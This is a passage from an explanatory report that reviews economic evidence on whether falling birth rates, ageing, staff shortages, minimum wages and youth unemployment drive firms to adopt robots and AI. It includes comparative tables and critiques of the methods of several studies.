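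The contrast fits their theory, but 31 countries is a small sample, and the comparison accounts only for differences in their 1935 income. Countries that lost many soldiers also differed in their governments, the damage they suffered and the foreign aid they received after 1945, any of which could affect income forty years later.

### How well the birth-rate results hold up

The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts the country results because they shrink as the economists account for more differences between countries. The table shows the gain in GDP per working-age adult, or in US wages, when the birth rate is one point lower. The gains are in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small. The number in brackets is the standard error, and a gain less than about twice its standard error could be due to chance.

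| Differences taken into account | Countries, one 50-year period | Countries, two 25-year periods | US localities, one 60-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting income and population | 23 (11) | 22 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Also education | 17 (11) | 18 (5) | 12 (3) |
| Also urbanisation | 21 (11) | 21 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Also region | 17 (12) | 15 (6) | 13 (3) |
| All of these together | 4 (12) | 11 (6) | 7 (2) |

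The last figure in the table also takes account of how many people worked in factories and on farms.

NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary from the research network that published the paper, reports that the results hold after controlling for education, urbanisation and region. That is fair for each control separately, at least over the shorter periods. When the economists include all of them over 50 years, the estimated effect almost disappears, and they say they can no longer isolate it with the data. Smith thinks low birth rates more likely went along with other advantages, and notes that the paper doesn't test for the quality of a country's institutions, which Acemoglu's earlier work treats as the main cause of prosperity.

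The US results hold up better, but Smith has another objection. Talented people could move from Gary, Indiana, to Boston, and from the 1970s many industries that needed them concentrated in a few cities. Wages in Boston would then have grown faster whatever its birth rate in 1940. Adjusting wages for education only partly solves this, because people with the same degree can differ greatly in skill.

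Other researchers have found that ageing slows growth. Maestas, Mullen and Powell reported in 2023 that when the share of people over 60 in a US state rose by 10 per cent, GDP per person ended the decade about 5.5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result but showed that the effect almost vanishes without the adjustments for each state's mix of industries. It is also no longer distinguishable from zero when Alaska, Hawaii and Washington DC are excluded. The second objection is stronger, because a solid result should survive dropping three small places, whereas a state's industries obviously affect its growth.

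Their own US results weaken under the same test. In the version with two 30-year periods, the industry adjustments reduce the wage gain from 11 to 7 per cent. The gain falls to 3 per cent when they add every other control, and to an insignificant 2 per cent when they compare each locality only with itself over time.

In 2025, Hayashi reached a similar conclusion to Maestas and colleagues by comparing countries. Among 52 countries where birth and death rates were already low, those with a 10 per cent higher ratio of older to younger adults had annual growth about 0.35 percentage points slower between 1990 and 2020. When Acemoglu and colleagues used the change in the ratio instead of its level, the relation disappeared. Hayashi used the level because, if young people do most of the research, their number affects how fast productivity grows. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that young workers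 more often do the manual work that machines replace. Both could be true, and the two tests measure different things. When Acemoglu and colleagues added Hayashi's ratio to their own analysis of these countries, the effect of birth rates remained.

### Fewer workers and fewer customers

Smith's most basic objection is that people buy things as well as make them. A firm invests in robots because it expects to sell what the robots produce, so it may have less reason to invest in a country with fewer people. He cites Acemoglu and Linn, who found that drug companies develop more new medicines when the market for them grows.

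Acemoglu and colleagues answer with their figures for total GDP, which should have fallen where births were low if the loss of customers had outweighed the push to automate. They found no fall. But their estimate is so imprecise that total GDP could have been about a quarter lower or a quarter higher for each one-point reduction in the birth rate, so Smith is right that they have not ruled out a large loss.

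The Bracero case avoids the problem because growers lost their pickers but kept their customers, who lived all over the country. Employers with unfilled vacancies today are in a similar position. Firms in ageing countries are too, for a time, because retirees stop producing but keep buying. A shrinking market becomes a bigger concern later, when the population is falling quickly.

### Are births in 1950 a fair test?

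Acemoglu and colleagues used old birth rates because economic growth can change the current age structure by attracting migrants and helping people live longer. Birth rates from 20 years earlier avoid that problem as long as parents could foresee growth no better than an economist could have from the income and population figures of the time. That assumption seems reasonable, but a third factor, such as better government, could still have lowered births in 1950 and raised growth decades later.

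Even a sound estimate may not apply to the coming decades. The world's birth rate was 3.78 per 100 people in 1950. The rate is now 0.63 in China, 0.6 in Japan and 0.46 in South Korea. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, quoted by Smith, compares two populations with low fertility. If women have 1.56 children on average, about 40 per cent of the population remains after a century, but if they have 0.75, only about 3.5 per cent remains. The countries in the study went through something like the first case but not the second. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't cover changes this fast, which might have different effects.

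### What carries over to AI

The birth-rate studies offer little guidance on timing, because the effects they measured took decades to build up. The tomato harvester is a better comparison. California's growers adopted it within a few years because it was already on sale, as AI is now. An office can subscribe to AI without constructing a building or waiting for a delivery, so a shortage could affect its use faster than it affected the use of robots. But the growers lost a large part of their workforce at once, by law, and few employers today face such a sudden loss.

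AI also differs from robots in where it comes from. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines can lower wages if they arrive because technology has advanced elsewhere, but not if a country develops them because it is short of workers. In an interview with MIT News, Acemoglu used this distinction to explain why robots seem to have harmed workers less in Germany, where they made up for missing staff, than in the United States, where more of them displaced people. This also partly resolves Smith's complaint that Acemoglu tells the public to welcome automation in ageing countries and fear it elsewhere.

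Most countries are in the second position with AI. A few companies sell much the same systems to a Japanese firm that cannot find clerks and to a bank with hundreds of applicants for every post. The history of shortages is therefore a poor reason to expect that AI will be used mainly where workers are scarce, or that it will leave job seekers unaffected. The birth-rate study calls its evidence on technology indirect, and MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) says that responses in the age of AI may differ from those of past decades.

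The kind of work matters too. Robots replaced people who did physical tasks in factories, but ageing countries were no more inclined than others to adopt computers, the nearest thing to AI in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. The larger share of computing patents in low-birth countries suggests otherwise, but firms elsewhere can use the software a country invents. If AI mostly does office work, it will help little with the shortages in care and construction. Employers there would be more like the lettuce growers of 1965, who had no machine to replace the missing workers and grew less lettuce.

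## Are firms that lack staff adopting AI faster?

Surveys suggest that firms short of staff adopt AI and other automation somewhat more often than firms that can hire. But the difference is small compared with the overall growth in AI use, and most of the careful estimates cover either older kinds of AI or automation in general. Adopting AI can also cause staff shortages, because firms need people to make it work.

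### Automation in ageing countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper. Between 2022 and 2025 the World Bank interviewed 89,380 private firms in 144 countries and asked them to describe, in their own words, any new process they had recently introduced. About 14,000 firms described one. Nguyen had Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, sort the answers into those that mentioned AI, those that described robots or other automation, and the rest. The first group included a toy maker in Moldova that had handed assembly work to "AI hardware", and the second included a manufacturer in Sierra Leone that had put automatic equipment on a production line.

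Claude classified 1,656 firms, 1.9 per cent of the total, as adopters. Nguyen sorted 50 answers by hand as a check and agreed with Claude on 90 per cent. Only 221 of the adopters mentioned AI, so the main result is about automation in general.

Nguyen then compared firms in countries with different old-age dependency ratios, holding constant national income, internet use, region, survey year, and firm size and sector. Where the ratio was 10 points higher, a firm was 0.6 percentage points more likely to have automated. That is about 30 per cent of the average rate, or roughly 25 firms in 1,000 instead of 19. The table shows how this estimate varies.

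| Firms compared | Rise in adoption when the ratio is 10 points higher (percentage points) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.6 | Unlikely |
| Manufacturing | 1.2 | Unlikely |
| Services | 0.3 | Yes |
| Fewer than 20 employees | 0.3 | Borderline |
| 20 to 99 employees | 0.5 | Yes |
| 100 or more employees | 1.6 | Very unlikely |
| Low-income countries | 0.9 | Borderline |
| Middle-income countries | 0.7 | Unlikely |
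| Advanced economies | 0.7 | Yes |
| All firms, counting only adopters that mention AI | 0.1 | Borderline |

Ageing is clearly associated with automation in factories but not in services, as it was with industrial robots. When Nguyen counts as adopters only the 221 firms that mention AI, service firms are more likely than factories to be adopters. Nguyen calls this a reversal of the sector pattern, but it doesn't show whether ageing pushes service firms towards AI, and 221 adopters are probably too few to tell.

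The result for advanced economies matters most for the argument about AI and labour shortages, but it is also the least certain. The central estimate is the same as for middle-income countries, but the margin of error ranges from a fall twice as large as the estimate to a rise four times as large. Nguyen compared only 27 advanced economies, nearly all of which have old populations.

### Is ageing the cause?

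Older countries may have other advantages, such as better schools or government, that help their firms automate. Nguyen tried to address this with an instrumental variable built from each country's population in 2000. People who were 40 to 44 then are 65 to 69 in 2025, whatever has happened to the economy since. Nguyen multiplied the size of each age group by its worldwide survival rate over the next 25 years to predict the country's old-age dependency ratio in 2025.

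For instance, suppose a country had 4 million people aged 40 and over in 2000 and 8 million younger ones. If half of the older group and 95 per cent of the younger group survive, it has 2 million people over 65 and 7.6 million of working age, so the predicted ratio is 26 people over 65 for every 100 of working age. Using world survival rates keeps a country's recent prosperity from affecting the prediction through how long its people live. The spread of AI also could not have changed who was alive in 2000. The estimated rise in adoption was 0.9 points with the predicted ratio, compared with 0.7 in an ordinary regression of the same form.

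Hidden advantages could still be inflating the result, although Nguyen takes the larger figure as a sign that they are not. If countries with many 40-year-olds in 2000 also had better schools, the predicted ratio reflects the schools too, and both estimates are too high. Nguyen concedes in a footnote that the method may only move the problem to an earlier date. The instrument is good evidence that automation did not cause the ageing, but few people would have suspected that it did.

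Some of Nguyen's other results also count against a general shortage of workers as the explanation. If a shortage drove automation, firms should automate more where the working-age population is growing slowly or shrinking, but Nguyen found no such relation. Birth rates 20 years earlier did not clearly predict automation either. Nguyen concludes that firms respond to ageing that has built up over decades. That would fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation for robots, in which adoption depends on the ratio of middle-aged to older workers.

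Nguyen's estimate also depends on how firms are weighted. The World Bank supplies weights that make each country's sample represent all its registered private firms, most of which are small. With those weights, the estimated rise in adoption falls to about 0.3 points and could be due to chance.

Nguyen estimates that where the ratio is 10 points higher, firms need about 16 per cent fewer workers for the same sales and pay each worker about 41 per cent more. Too few firms automated recently to explain gaps that large. Either firms in older countries automated long ago, or those countries differ in ways that Nguyen's comparison doesn't capture.

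Ageing may also encourage firms to build automation for others. Nguyen counted 589 firms that had put AI or automation into something they sell, such as a Hungarian company whose AI helps shops predict how much stock they will need with fewer staff. These firms were also more common in countries with older populations, in both services and manufacturing. Only 82 of them had automated their own work.

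### German firms with unfilled posts

Carioli and colleagues had a more direct measure of staff shortages than the age of a country's population. They used a survey by ZEW, an economic research centre in Mannheim, that asked German firms what had happened to their 2017 vacancies. They counted a vacancy as a shortage if the firm failed to fill it, filled it late, or filled it with someone who lacked the required skills. This definition is loose, since a post filled two months late counts as much as one that stayed empty. By this measure, 37 per cent of firms had a shortage.

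The next year's survey included questions about AI. Carioli and colleagues left out firms that had used AI before 2017, so that the shortage came before the adoption. Of the remaining 2,973 firms, 86 had adopted AI. The adoption rate was 4.2 per cent among firms with a shortage and 2.1 per cent among those without.

Some of this gap arises because growing, research-heavy firms both advertise more posts and buy more technology. An average firm with every post filled had an estimated 2.4 per cent chance of adopting AI, after allowing for size, age, research spending, the share of graduates, recent purchases of equipment and industry. Five unfilled posts added 2.2 percentage points, nearly doubling that chance. Hiring five more people added only 0.2 points, so the firm's growth alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

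They also used two instruments. The first was the number of people working for bankrupt firms in the same district, since a firm should find it easier to hire when its neighbours are failing. The second was the average number of vacancies among firms in the same district and narrowly defined industry, since competition for staff should make hiring harder. With these instruments, a 10 per cent rise in unfilled posts raises the estimated chance of adopting AI by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly double the 0.1 in the simple estimate.

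The bankruptcy instrument is plausible, although firms in weak districts may also have less money for AI. The vacancy instrument is more doubtful. For example, a boom in the software market could leave software firms in Munich with many vacancies and also give them a reason to adopt AI. Carioli and colleagues adjust for only 16 broad industries, so a boom in a narrower industry could affect both vacancies and AI adoption. The two instruments give similar results, but this is reassuring only if at least one of them is sound.

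The link between shortages and AI adoption came almost entirely from firms looking for graduates, especially in computing, mathematics, engineering or science. Firms that had not advertised for graduates showed no such link. Carioli and colleagues conclude that firms use AI for skilled as well as routine work. Nguyen, by contrast, found the clearest response in factories replacing manual work.

The AI in the data for 2018 is also old. About half of the German adopters used image recognition, about half used machine learning and only 31 per cent used programs that understood language. None had anything like today's LLMs. Carioli and colleagues therefore added surveys from 2021, 2023 and 2025, which cover AI use up to 2024. Firms that had reported any shortage in 2017 were about 4 percentage points more likely to have used AI at some point in those later years. But this result pools the three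 surveys, so it does not separate firms that started with generative AI from firms that had started earlier. Some firms that were short of staff in 2017 will also have had no trouble hiring by 2024.

### Large firms automate and small ones cut back

According to Statistics Netherlands' *Staff shortages mean business is turning to automation* (2026), 64 per cent of Dutch firms were short of staff in April 2026. The most common response, given by 29.7 per cent of all firms, was to aim for more automation, such as robots or AI. A year earlier, 24.7 per cent gave that answer and a larger share were trying to attract staff with better pay and conditions, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Two-thirds of businesses are struggling with staff shortages* (2025). The table gives the main answers as a percentage of all firms of each size. Firms could choose up to two answers.

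| Response to the shortage | Small firms (5–49 workers), 2025 → 2026 | Medium firms (50–249), 2025 → 2026 | Large firms (250 or more), 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automation | 19.3 → 20.1 | 25.5 → 28.1 | 29.9 → 40.4 |
| Better pay or conditions | 25.3 → 23.2 | 31.8 → 26.1 | 31.7 → 25.9 |
| Producing or offering less | 19.5 → 20.1 | 15.4 → 15.5 | 12.0 → 8.7 |
| Recruiting abroad | 7.3 → 7.7 | 11.9 → 10.5 | 10.0 → 11.6 |

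Most of the shift happened among large firms. Small firms hardly changed their answers, and as many were cutting production as were turning to automation. This is consistent with AI's setup cost, which large firms can spread over more tasks.

The share of Dutch firms with a shortage fell slightly over that year, from about two-thirds in April 2025. Something else must therefore have made automation more attractive, and the obvious candidate is that AI improved. The largest increase, from 28.5 to 44.1 per cent, was in information and communication, where much of the work is done on a screen. In hotels and restaurants the figure rose only from 13.8 to 14.2 per cent.

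These are statements of intent, however. A firm that is aiming for more automation may have bought a system, asked for a quotation or only discussed the idea. Statistics Netherlands also combines robots and AI in one answer option. In 2025 the published wording of that option was about automating more tasks, but the later wording gives robots and AI support as examples, which may have prompted some firms to choose it.

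Evidence of what American firms actually did is available only up to 2021. In *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*, Harford, He and Qiu (2026) studied 119,004 earnings calls, in which managers of 4,261 listed companies discussed results with investors. They trained a language model to pick out sentences about hiring difficulties, including indirect ones such as "an intense hiring environment", and measured each company's exposure as the share of such sentences in its calls. The measure rose after the United States tightened immigration rules in 2017 and again after it increased unemployment benefits in 2020, so it seems to reflect real difficulty in hiring.

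In the year after companies talked more about labour shortages, they spent more on equipment and research and employed fewer people per million dollars of assets. They also invested more in AI staff and took out more AI patents. Over three years they patented more production processes, with no clear increase in other patents. This is what we would expect if they were trying to save labour, since a general rise in invention would have increased both kinds of patent. Some managers may still have mentioned scarce staff to justify machines they already wanted. Harford and colleagues tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, and the results held.

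Companies short of finance raised wages more and invested less in saving labour. Companies with more power to set wages did the opposite, as one would expect if a raise for newcomers has to go to existing staff too.

The American, Dutch and worldwide evidence therefore all indicates that a shortage leads to automation mainly in firms that can afford it. Small firms are more likely to do less business, and firms without access to finance are more likely to pay workers more.

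### Staff who can make AI work

Firms may be slower to adopt AI if they lack staff with the expertise to use it. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used Eurostat's surveys of firms with at least ten employees to compare 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported "mismatch" obstacles, meaning that they lacked expertise or suitable data, had incompatible systems, or saw no use for AI. Cost and worries about law, ethics and privacy were the most important obstacles between 2021 and 2024. By 2025 mismatch had replaced them, and complaints about lack of expertise had grown fastest. Industries that had invested more in computer training and specialists before 2021 also used more AI.

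These results fit the idea that shortages can delay automation as well as prompt it. When Statistics Netherlands asked Dutch firms what stopped them from raising productivity, 30 per cent named a shortage of staff, the most common answer.

Cette and colleagues also found that adoption was highest in industries with more workers aged 25 to 49, and lower in those with an unusually large share of workers over 50 or under 25. They suggest that workers aged 25 to 49 have enough experience to use AI well and are less afraid that it will replace them. The pattern was much weaker in industries with high AI exposure.

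This seems to contradict Nguyen, who found more automation in older countries. But Nguyen's ratio is high when many people have already retired, while an industry with many workers over 50 still has those workers. Cette and colleagues also control for whatever all industries in a country share, including national ageing. Both results could be right if firms automate after older workers leave and find it harder to automate while they are still there. Nguyen's estimate for advanced economies is too uncertain to show whether the two results conflict in Europe.

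Populations age too slowly to explain the recent rise in AI use by European firms. The UN expects the world's old-age dependency ratio to rise by about 10 points between 2025 and 2050, and Nguyen calculates that this would add 0.6 percentage points to the share of firms that automate. In the European countries and industries that Cette and colleagues studied, the average share of firms using at least three kinds of AI rose from about 3 to about 15 per cent in four years. The two figures measure different things, and ageing may matter more once automation is common.

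AI adoption also does not seem to be highest where shortages are worst. In the Netherlands, shortages were most widespread in construction in 2025, affecting more than 80 per cent of firms. Across the EU countries in the study, about 5 per cent or fewer of construction firms used three kinds of AI that year, and the share was no higher among hotels and restaurants. It was above 20 per cent in IT services, publishing and telecommunications.

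### Does AI relieve shortages or create them?

Adopting AI can also cause staff shortages, which makes the surveys harder to interpret. For example, an insurer with five vacancies for claims clerks might buy AI to read the claims, withdraw those advertisements and advertise for two software engineers, whom it cannot find. A researcher who surveyed the insurer that month would record a firm that uses AI and lacks skilled staff. The researcher could easily mistake the shortage of engineers for the reason the insurer adopted AI, when it was a result.

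Carioli and colleagues guarded against this mistake by measuring shortages in 2017 and AI use afterwards. This helps, but a firm that planned to introduce AI in 2018 may already have been looking for engineers in 2017. Their strongest result, that the link is confined to firms seeking graduates and technical staff, is what one would expect if firms were hiring people to introduce AI, but also if they were using AI to do graduates' work.

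AI can also hide the effect of shortages on adoption by ending the shortages. If the insurer had needed no engineers after adopting AI, the researcher would have found AI and no shortage, and might have concluded that shortages don't affect adoption. Carioli and colleagues' estimate grew when they used instrumental variables, as expected if this second error is the larger one, but a flawed instrument could produce the same increase.

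Filippucci and colleagues surveyed employers and found that shortages were closely linked to the technology a firm uses. The highly productive firms they surveyed responded to gaps in specific skills by automating, reorganising and training people. Harford and colleagues found that, among the American companies they studied, those that invested in equipment and new processes had less trouble with shortages later. Together these findings suggest that shortages lead to automation, which then reduces the shortages, at least in firms with the money and skill to carry it out.

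Dorville and colleagues compared yearly changes in labour market tightness from 2010 to 2019 across whole industries instead of single firms. They accounted for the business cycle and the skills of each sector's workforce, according to the OECD's *From symptoms to solutions*. AI that substitutes for labour reduced tightness, while the spread of other digital technology increased it.

The two findings are consistent. An insurer that moves its records online needs engineers to run the new system and may still need as many clerks, so it has more vacancies. An insurer that buys AI to read claims also needs some engineers but no longer needs the clerks. The overall effect depends on whether the technology removes more vacancies than it adds, and on whether displaced workers can fill the new ones, since claims clerks rarely become software engineers within a few months.

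The period ends before generative AI, so the result may not apply to current systems, which can do much more than the AI that reduced tightness in those years. Tightness also falls whether the insurer withdraws its five advertisements or dismisses five clerks, so it is unclear from a lower figure whether AI is filling gaps or putting people out of work.

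## Does high youth unemployment slow automation?

If firms automate because workers are scarce, a surplus of workers should slow automation. Jobless people compete for vacancies, which holds pay down, and an employer with 40 applicants for every post spends little on recruiting. Replacing workers with machines therefore saves less money. By this argument, countries with many unemployed young people should automate late, because beginners are usually the cheapest workers to hire.

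The argument can easily fail. For example, a hypothetical warehouse could either rent a sorting machine that does an hour's work for 9.50 or hire a school-leaver.

| Situation | Cost of an hour's work by hand | Is the machine cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Few applicants: wage of 10, recruitment costs of 1 an hour | 11.00 | Yes |
| Many applicants: wage of 9, recruitment costs of 0.25 | 9.25 | No |
| Many applicants, but a minimum wage of 10 | 10.25 | Yes |
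| Many applicants, who each leave after a year and spend the first month learning | 10.09 | Yes |

High unemployment deters automation only if wages can fall, new staff are productive from the first day, and the unemployed can do the work. A minimum wage prevents jobseekers from accepting less than the legal minimum. If a warehouse worker needs a month of training and leaves after a year, the employer pays twelve months' wages for eleven months of work. Unemployed school-leavers do not reduce the cost of hiring nurses, because they are not qualified for the job.

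AI weakens the argument further, because the less it costs, the lower wages must fall before hiring a person is cheaper. If AI did the same hour of work for 0.50, and a worker on the same wage spent 15 minutes checking it, that wage would have to fall below about 0.67 an hour. No plausible rise in youth unemployment would push pay that low in a rich country.

### What minimum wages reveal

The argument assumes that firms automate less when labour is cheap. Minimum wage increases are a good test of this because they raise pay on a known date, whether or not workers are scarce.

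*People versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) used US survey data from 1980 to 2015 to study low-skilled workers in jobs that machines could plausibly do, such as supermarket cashier. It estimated that raising the minimum wage by a dollar, in 2015 prices, cut the automatable share of low-skilled jobs by 0.43 percentage points, and by 0.99 points in manufacturing. Workers in automatable jobs were also more likely to be out of work after an increase in the minimum wage, especially the youngest and the oldest. *People versus machines in the UK* (Lordan, 2019) found modest effects, though they were larger in recent years.

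Those two studies measured jobs, so they do not show whether employers replaced workers with machines or simply cut staff. Later researchers studied the technology itself. Dai and Qiu's *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* found that after large state minimum-wage increases, American workplaces spent between $10,328 and $66,808 more a year on information technology for three years, while employment fell slightly. Research summarised by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, links minimum-wage rises to more automation patents but not to more patents of other kinds.

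The most recent study, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and four co-authors, used customs records to find out when American manufacturers first imported industrial robots. It followed about 240,000 firms from 1992 to 2021 and compared firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which share a local economy but not a minimum wage (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*). A 10 per cent higher minimum wage raised the likelihood of adopting robots by 8.4 per cent, so if 10 firms in 1,000 would have adopted robots anyway, about 11 would do so with the higher wage. The study did not examine what happened to the workers.

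Poorer countries are more comparable to places with many jobless young people. Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 per cent in 2016. *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) compares manufacturers that had employed many minimum-wage workers the year before with those that had employed few. Overall, the increase had no clear effect on robot imports. But among firms with 50 or more workers, those with more minimum-wage staff became more likely to import robots, and the effect was strongest in firms with 250 or more.

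The overall result reflects how few Turkish firms buy robots. During the study period, 716 of 465,587 manufacturers imported one, and among large firms 258 of 2,006 did. Minimum-wage workers made up 4.8 per cent of staff at the firms that imported robots, compared with over 40 per cent of all employees. Low-paid workers are mostly in small firms that would not buy a robot at either wage.

These studies support the assumption that pay affects automation, but the effect is small. If high youth unemployment cut low wages by 10 per cent, and the American robot result also held in reverse, which the study did not test, about 9 firms in 1,000 would buy robots instead of 10. The rapid spread of AI among European firms suggests that improvements in technology matter far more.

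### Cheap workers in Kenya and Latin America

Online freelancing is a harder test, because a client in a rich country can choose between a low-paid freelancer and AI for the same digital work. In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) studied freelancers in Nairobi who find clients on websites such as Upwork. Latif argues that firms have little reason to automate while freelancers are so cheap, since the savings may not cover the cost of automating and the risk of errors.

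Latif supports other parts of the study with a model and a survey. For the model, OpenAI's LLM GPT-4 scored each task from 1 to 10 on features such as how much the task depends on context. Latif corrected the scores by hand and combined them into an index of how far AI threatens a freelancer's income. For the survey, between January and July 2024, 52 freelancers answered questions about their work and their worries about AI, and 20 of them gave interviews.

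| Type of work | Modelled threat to income (−1 to +1) | Surveyed worry about losing work to AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Transcription | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 0.37 | 2.00 |

The writers worried the most, although their modelled threat was the lowest. Writing was an early use of LLMs, so they may have known something the model did not include. The sample of a few dozen people is too small to settle this, and Latif reached some of them through other participants.

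Neither the model nor the survey tests the claim that low pay delays automation. Latif takes the claim from earlier writers and did not collect data on what clients paid or why they chose a person over AI. The interviews give the claim mixed support. A customer-service agent said that the American company she worked for gave remote workers fewer benefits than its American staff, but still automated its replies to customers and moved her to back-office work.

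Freelancers also automate their own work. One web designer said his team used to build three websites a month and could now build three a week with AI. Unless clients order about four times as many websites, fewer designers can meet the demand. Latif also cites an estimate that jobs on one large platform fell by 24 per cent within two years of ChatGPT's release. Low pay may have protected some freelancers from AI, but freelancers still use AI in their work.

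In poorer countries, people without savings or benefits often cannot afford to be unemployed. Many do informal work instead, such as street trading, outside tax and labour law. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which about half of workers are informal. Formal firms use workers, ordinary equipment and imported AI, while informal businesses use only labour.

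The economists then simulated a 1 per cent cut in the world price of AI under two assumptions. If AI readily replaces formal workers, formal firms want fewer of them and people move into informal work. If AI and formal workers complement each other, cheaper AI increases formal employment, wages and investment. The result therefore depends on how easily the economists assume AI can replace workers.

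The model also shows how the cheap-labour argument could fail in a poor country. Formal firms buy AI at a price set abroad, so a local surplus of workers doesn't affect that price. Workers whom AI displaces can move freely into informal jobs, which should push down everyone's earnings. AI could therefore lower wages before low wages have done much to slow its adoption.

### Why slumps speed up automation

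American data suggest that plentiful labour does not slow automation. The economists Jaimovich and Siu found that most of the decline in middle-skill jobs, many of which consist of routine tasks, happened during recessions, when firms can choose from many applicants. Middle-skill occupations were also the only ones in which employment did not recover along with the economy.

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, studied almost 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2010–15. They compared 381 metropolitan areas by how badly the Great Recession of 2007–09 was likely to hit them. They predicted each area's job losses from its mix of industries before the crash and the national fall in employment in each industry, because an area's own employment figures can also reflect people moving in or out for other reasons. A city with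 many construction firms, for example, was likely to lose more jobs than one with many hospitals.

They then compared a city hit harder than 90 per cent of the others with one hit harder than only 10 per cent. Unemployment rose by about two percentage points more in the hard-hit city between 2007 and 2009. Afterwards, its job advertisements were about five percentage points more likely to include education or experience requirements, and two to three points more likely to include computer or analytical skill requirements. Employers there also bought more personal computers.

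Employers may become choosier when they have more applicants. *Downskilling*, a study of 82.5 million online advertisements, found that skill requirements fell as the US labour market improved between 2010 and 2014, so choosiness explains part of the pattern, but it does not seem to explain all of it. Hershbein and Kahn found that most of the gap in requirements between hard-hit and other cities remained in 2015, long after their unemployment rates had converged. The firms that raised their requirements early were the ones that kept them high, and firms that invested more in equipment were more likely to raise them. But Hershbein and Kahn's data include only one year before the crash, so they could not check whether requirements in the hard-hit cities were already rising.

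The effects differed between factories and offices. In hard-hit cities, production workers lost more jobs and employment in their occupations stayed low. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs did not decline relative to other cities, but employers asked more of the people they hired for them and paid them slightly more. This makes a slump especially hard for beginners. WorkRise, a research network on jobs and workers, reports that youth unemployment rises in recessions because firms hire fewer young people, while layoffs rise at similar rates for young and experienced workers. People with at least 15 years' experience become more likely to be hired than others.

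A firm may automate during a slump because the disruption loses it less profit when it has few customers. Suppose new office software costs 20,000 and saves 50,000 in wages over its life, but installing it disrupts work for a month. In a boom, the disruption loses the firm 40,000 in profit, so the total cost of 60,000 exceeds the saving. In a slump, the firm loses only 10,000, so the total cost is 30,000. The software is then worth buying even if wages fall by a tenth and the saving drops to 45,000. Managers may also pay more attention to efficiency when sales are falling, and outdated firms are more likely to close.

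Automation during slumps is consistent with the evidence that scarce labour encourages automation, because the two effects work over different lengths of time. A fall in births makes workers scarcer for decades, so a firm can expect a machine to save expensive labour throughout its life. A slump usually makes applicants plentiful for a few years at most. A firm buying equipment that will last ten years has little reason to respond to a temporary surplus of applicants, but it has good reason to install the equipment while business is slow. The long-run cost of labour therefore influences how much firms automate, while slumps influence the timing.

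Slumps also leave some firms without the money to invest, and Harford and colleagues found that companies short of finance did less to save labour. Neither the birth-rate studies nor the recession studies test the effect of high youth unemployment that lasts for ten years without a general slump.

If firms automated gradually, a few workers at a time would need new skills. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's warning that when the changes happen in a recession, large numbers of people can find their skills out of date at once.

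### China, South Korea, Japan and India

Comparing countries is a rougher test, but it shows whether a country can have both many robots and many jobless young people. The table uses official unemployment rates and the International Federation of Robotics' counts of new industrial robots. The unemployment rates cover different ages and years, so small differences between them mean little.

| Country | Youth unemployment rate | Share of people aged 65 and over | Robots installed in 2024 |
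|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.9% (ages 16–24, without students, August 2025) | about 16% | about 295,000 |
| South Korea | 5.9% (ages 15–29, 2024) | about 20% | about 30,600 |
| Japan | about 4% (ages 15–24, 2024) | about 29% | about 44,500 |
| India | 10.2% (ages 15–29, 2023–24) | about 7% | about 9,100 |

Japan fits the idea that scarce labour leads to automation, with an old population, few jobless young people and many robots. India fits the argument that cheap labour slows automation, since it has a young population and many people looking for work, and installs few robots. But India is also much poorer than the others and has less of the heavy industry that uses robots, so its surplus of young workers may not be why it installs so few.

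China is the clearest counterexample. It installed more robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined, and more than 30 times as many as India, although its youth unemployment was high too. Labour costs still matter to Chinese firms. Lichtenberg reports a study of 2008 to 2012 in which a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage made firms more likely to adopt robots, particularly private firms and highly productive ones. China's ageing workforce and its factory pay, which is well above India's, fit this pattern of robot adoption better than youth unemployment does.

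South Korea is a less obvious case because its youth unemployment rate is low. But in 2024, more than 400,000 South Koreans aged 15 to 29 were neither working nor looking for work and told the statistics office that they were simply resting. South Korea also had the world's highest robot density in 2023, with 1,012 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 470 in China and 419 in Japan. It therefore combines heavy automation with a large group of young people outside work, few of whom count as unemployed.

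The governments of China, South Korea, Japan and India are all promoting AI, whatever the state of their youth labour markets. China's plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. South Korea's main AI law, in force since January 2026, supports the industry and sets requirements for systems that could seriously affect people's lives or rights. Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use, and India's national AI programme, approved in 2024, pays for computing power and training.

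Many jobless young people in China and South Korea are graduates who want office work, so they do little to lower welders' pay or weaken employers' reasons for replacing welders with robots. AI, by contrast, does office work, so those graduates could in principle compete with it by accepting lower pay. But a graduate who offered to work for a fifth less would still cost far more than the AI in the warehouse example.

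## Which routine tasks can AI do, and are they the ones employers cannot fill?

AI is best at office work, such as answering customers, drafting documents and writing code. Except in computing, this work overlaps little with the jobs employers cannot fill.

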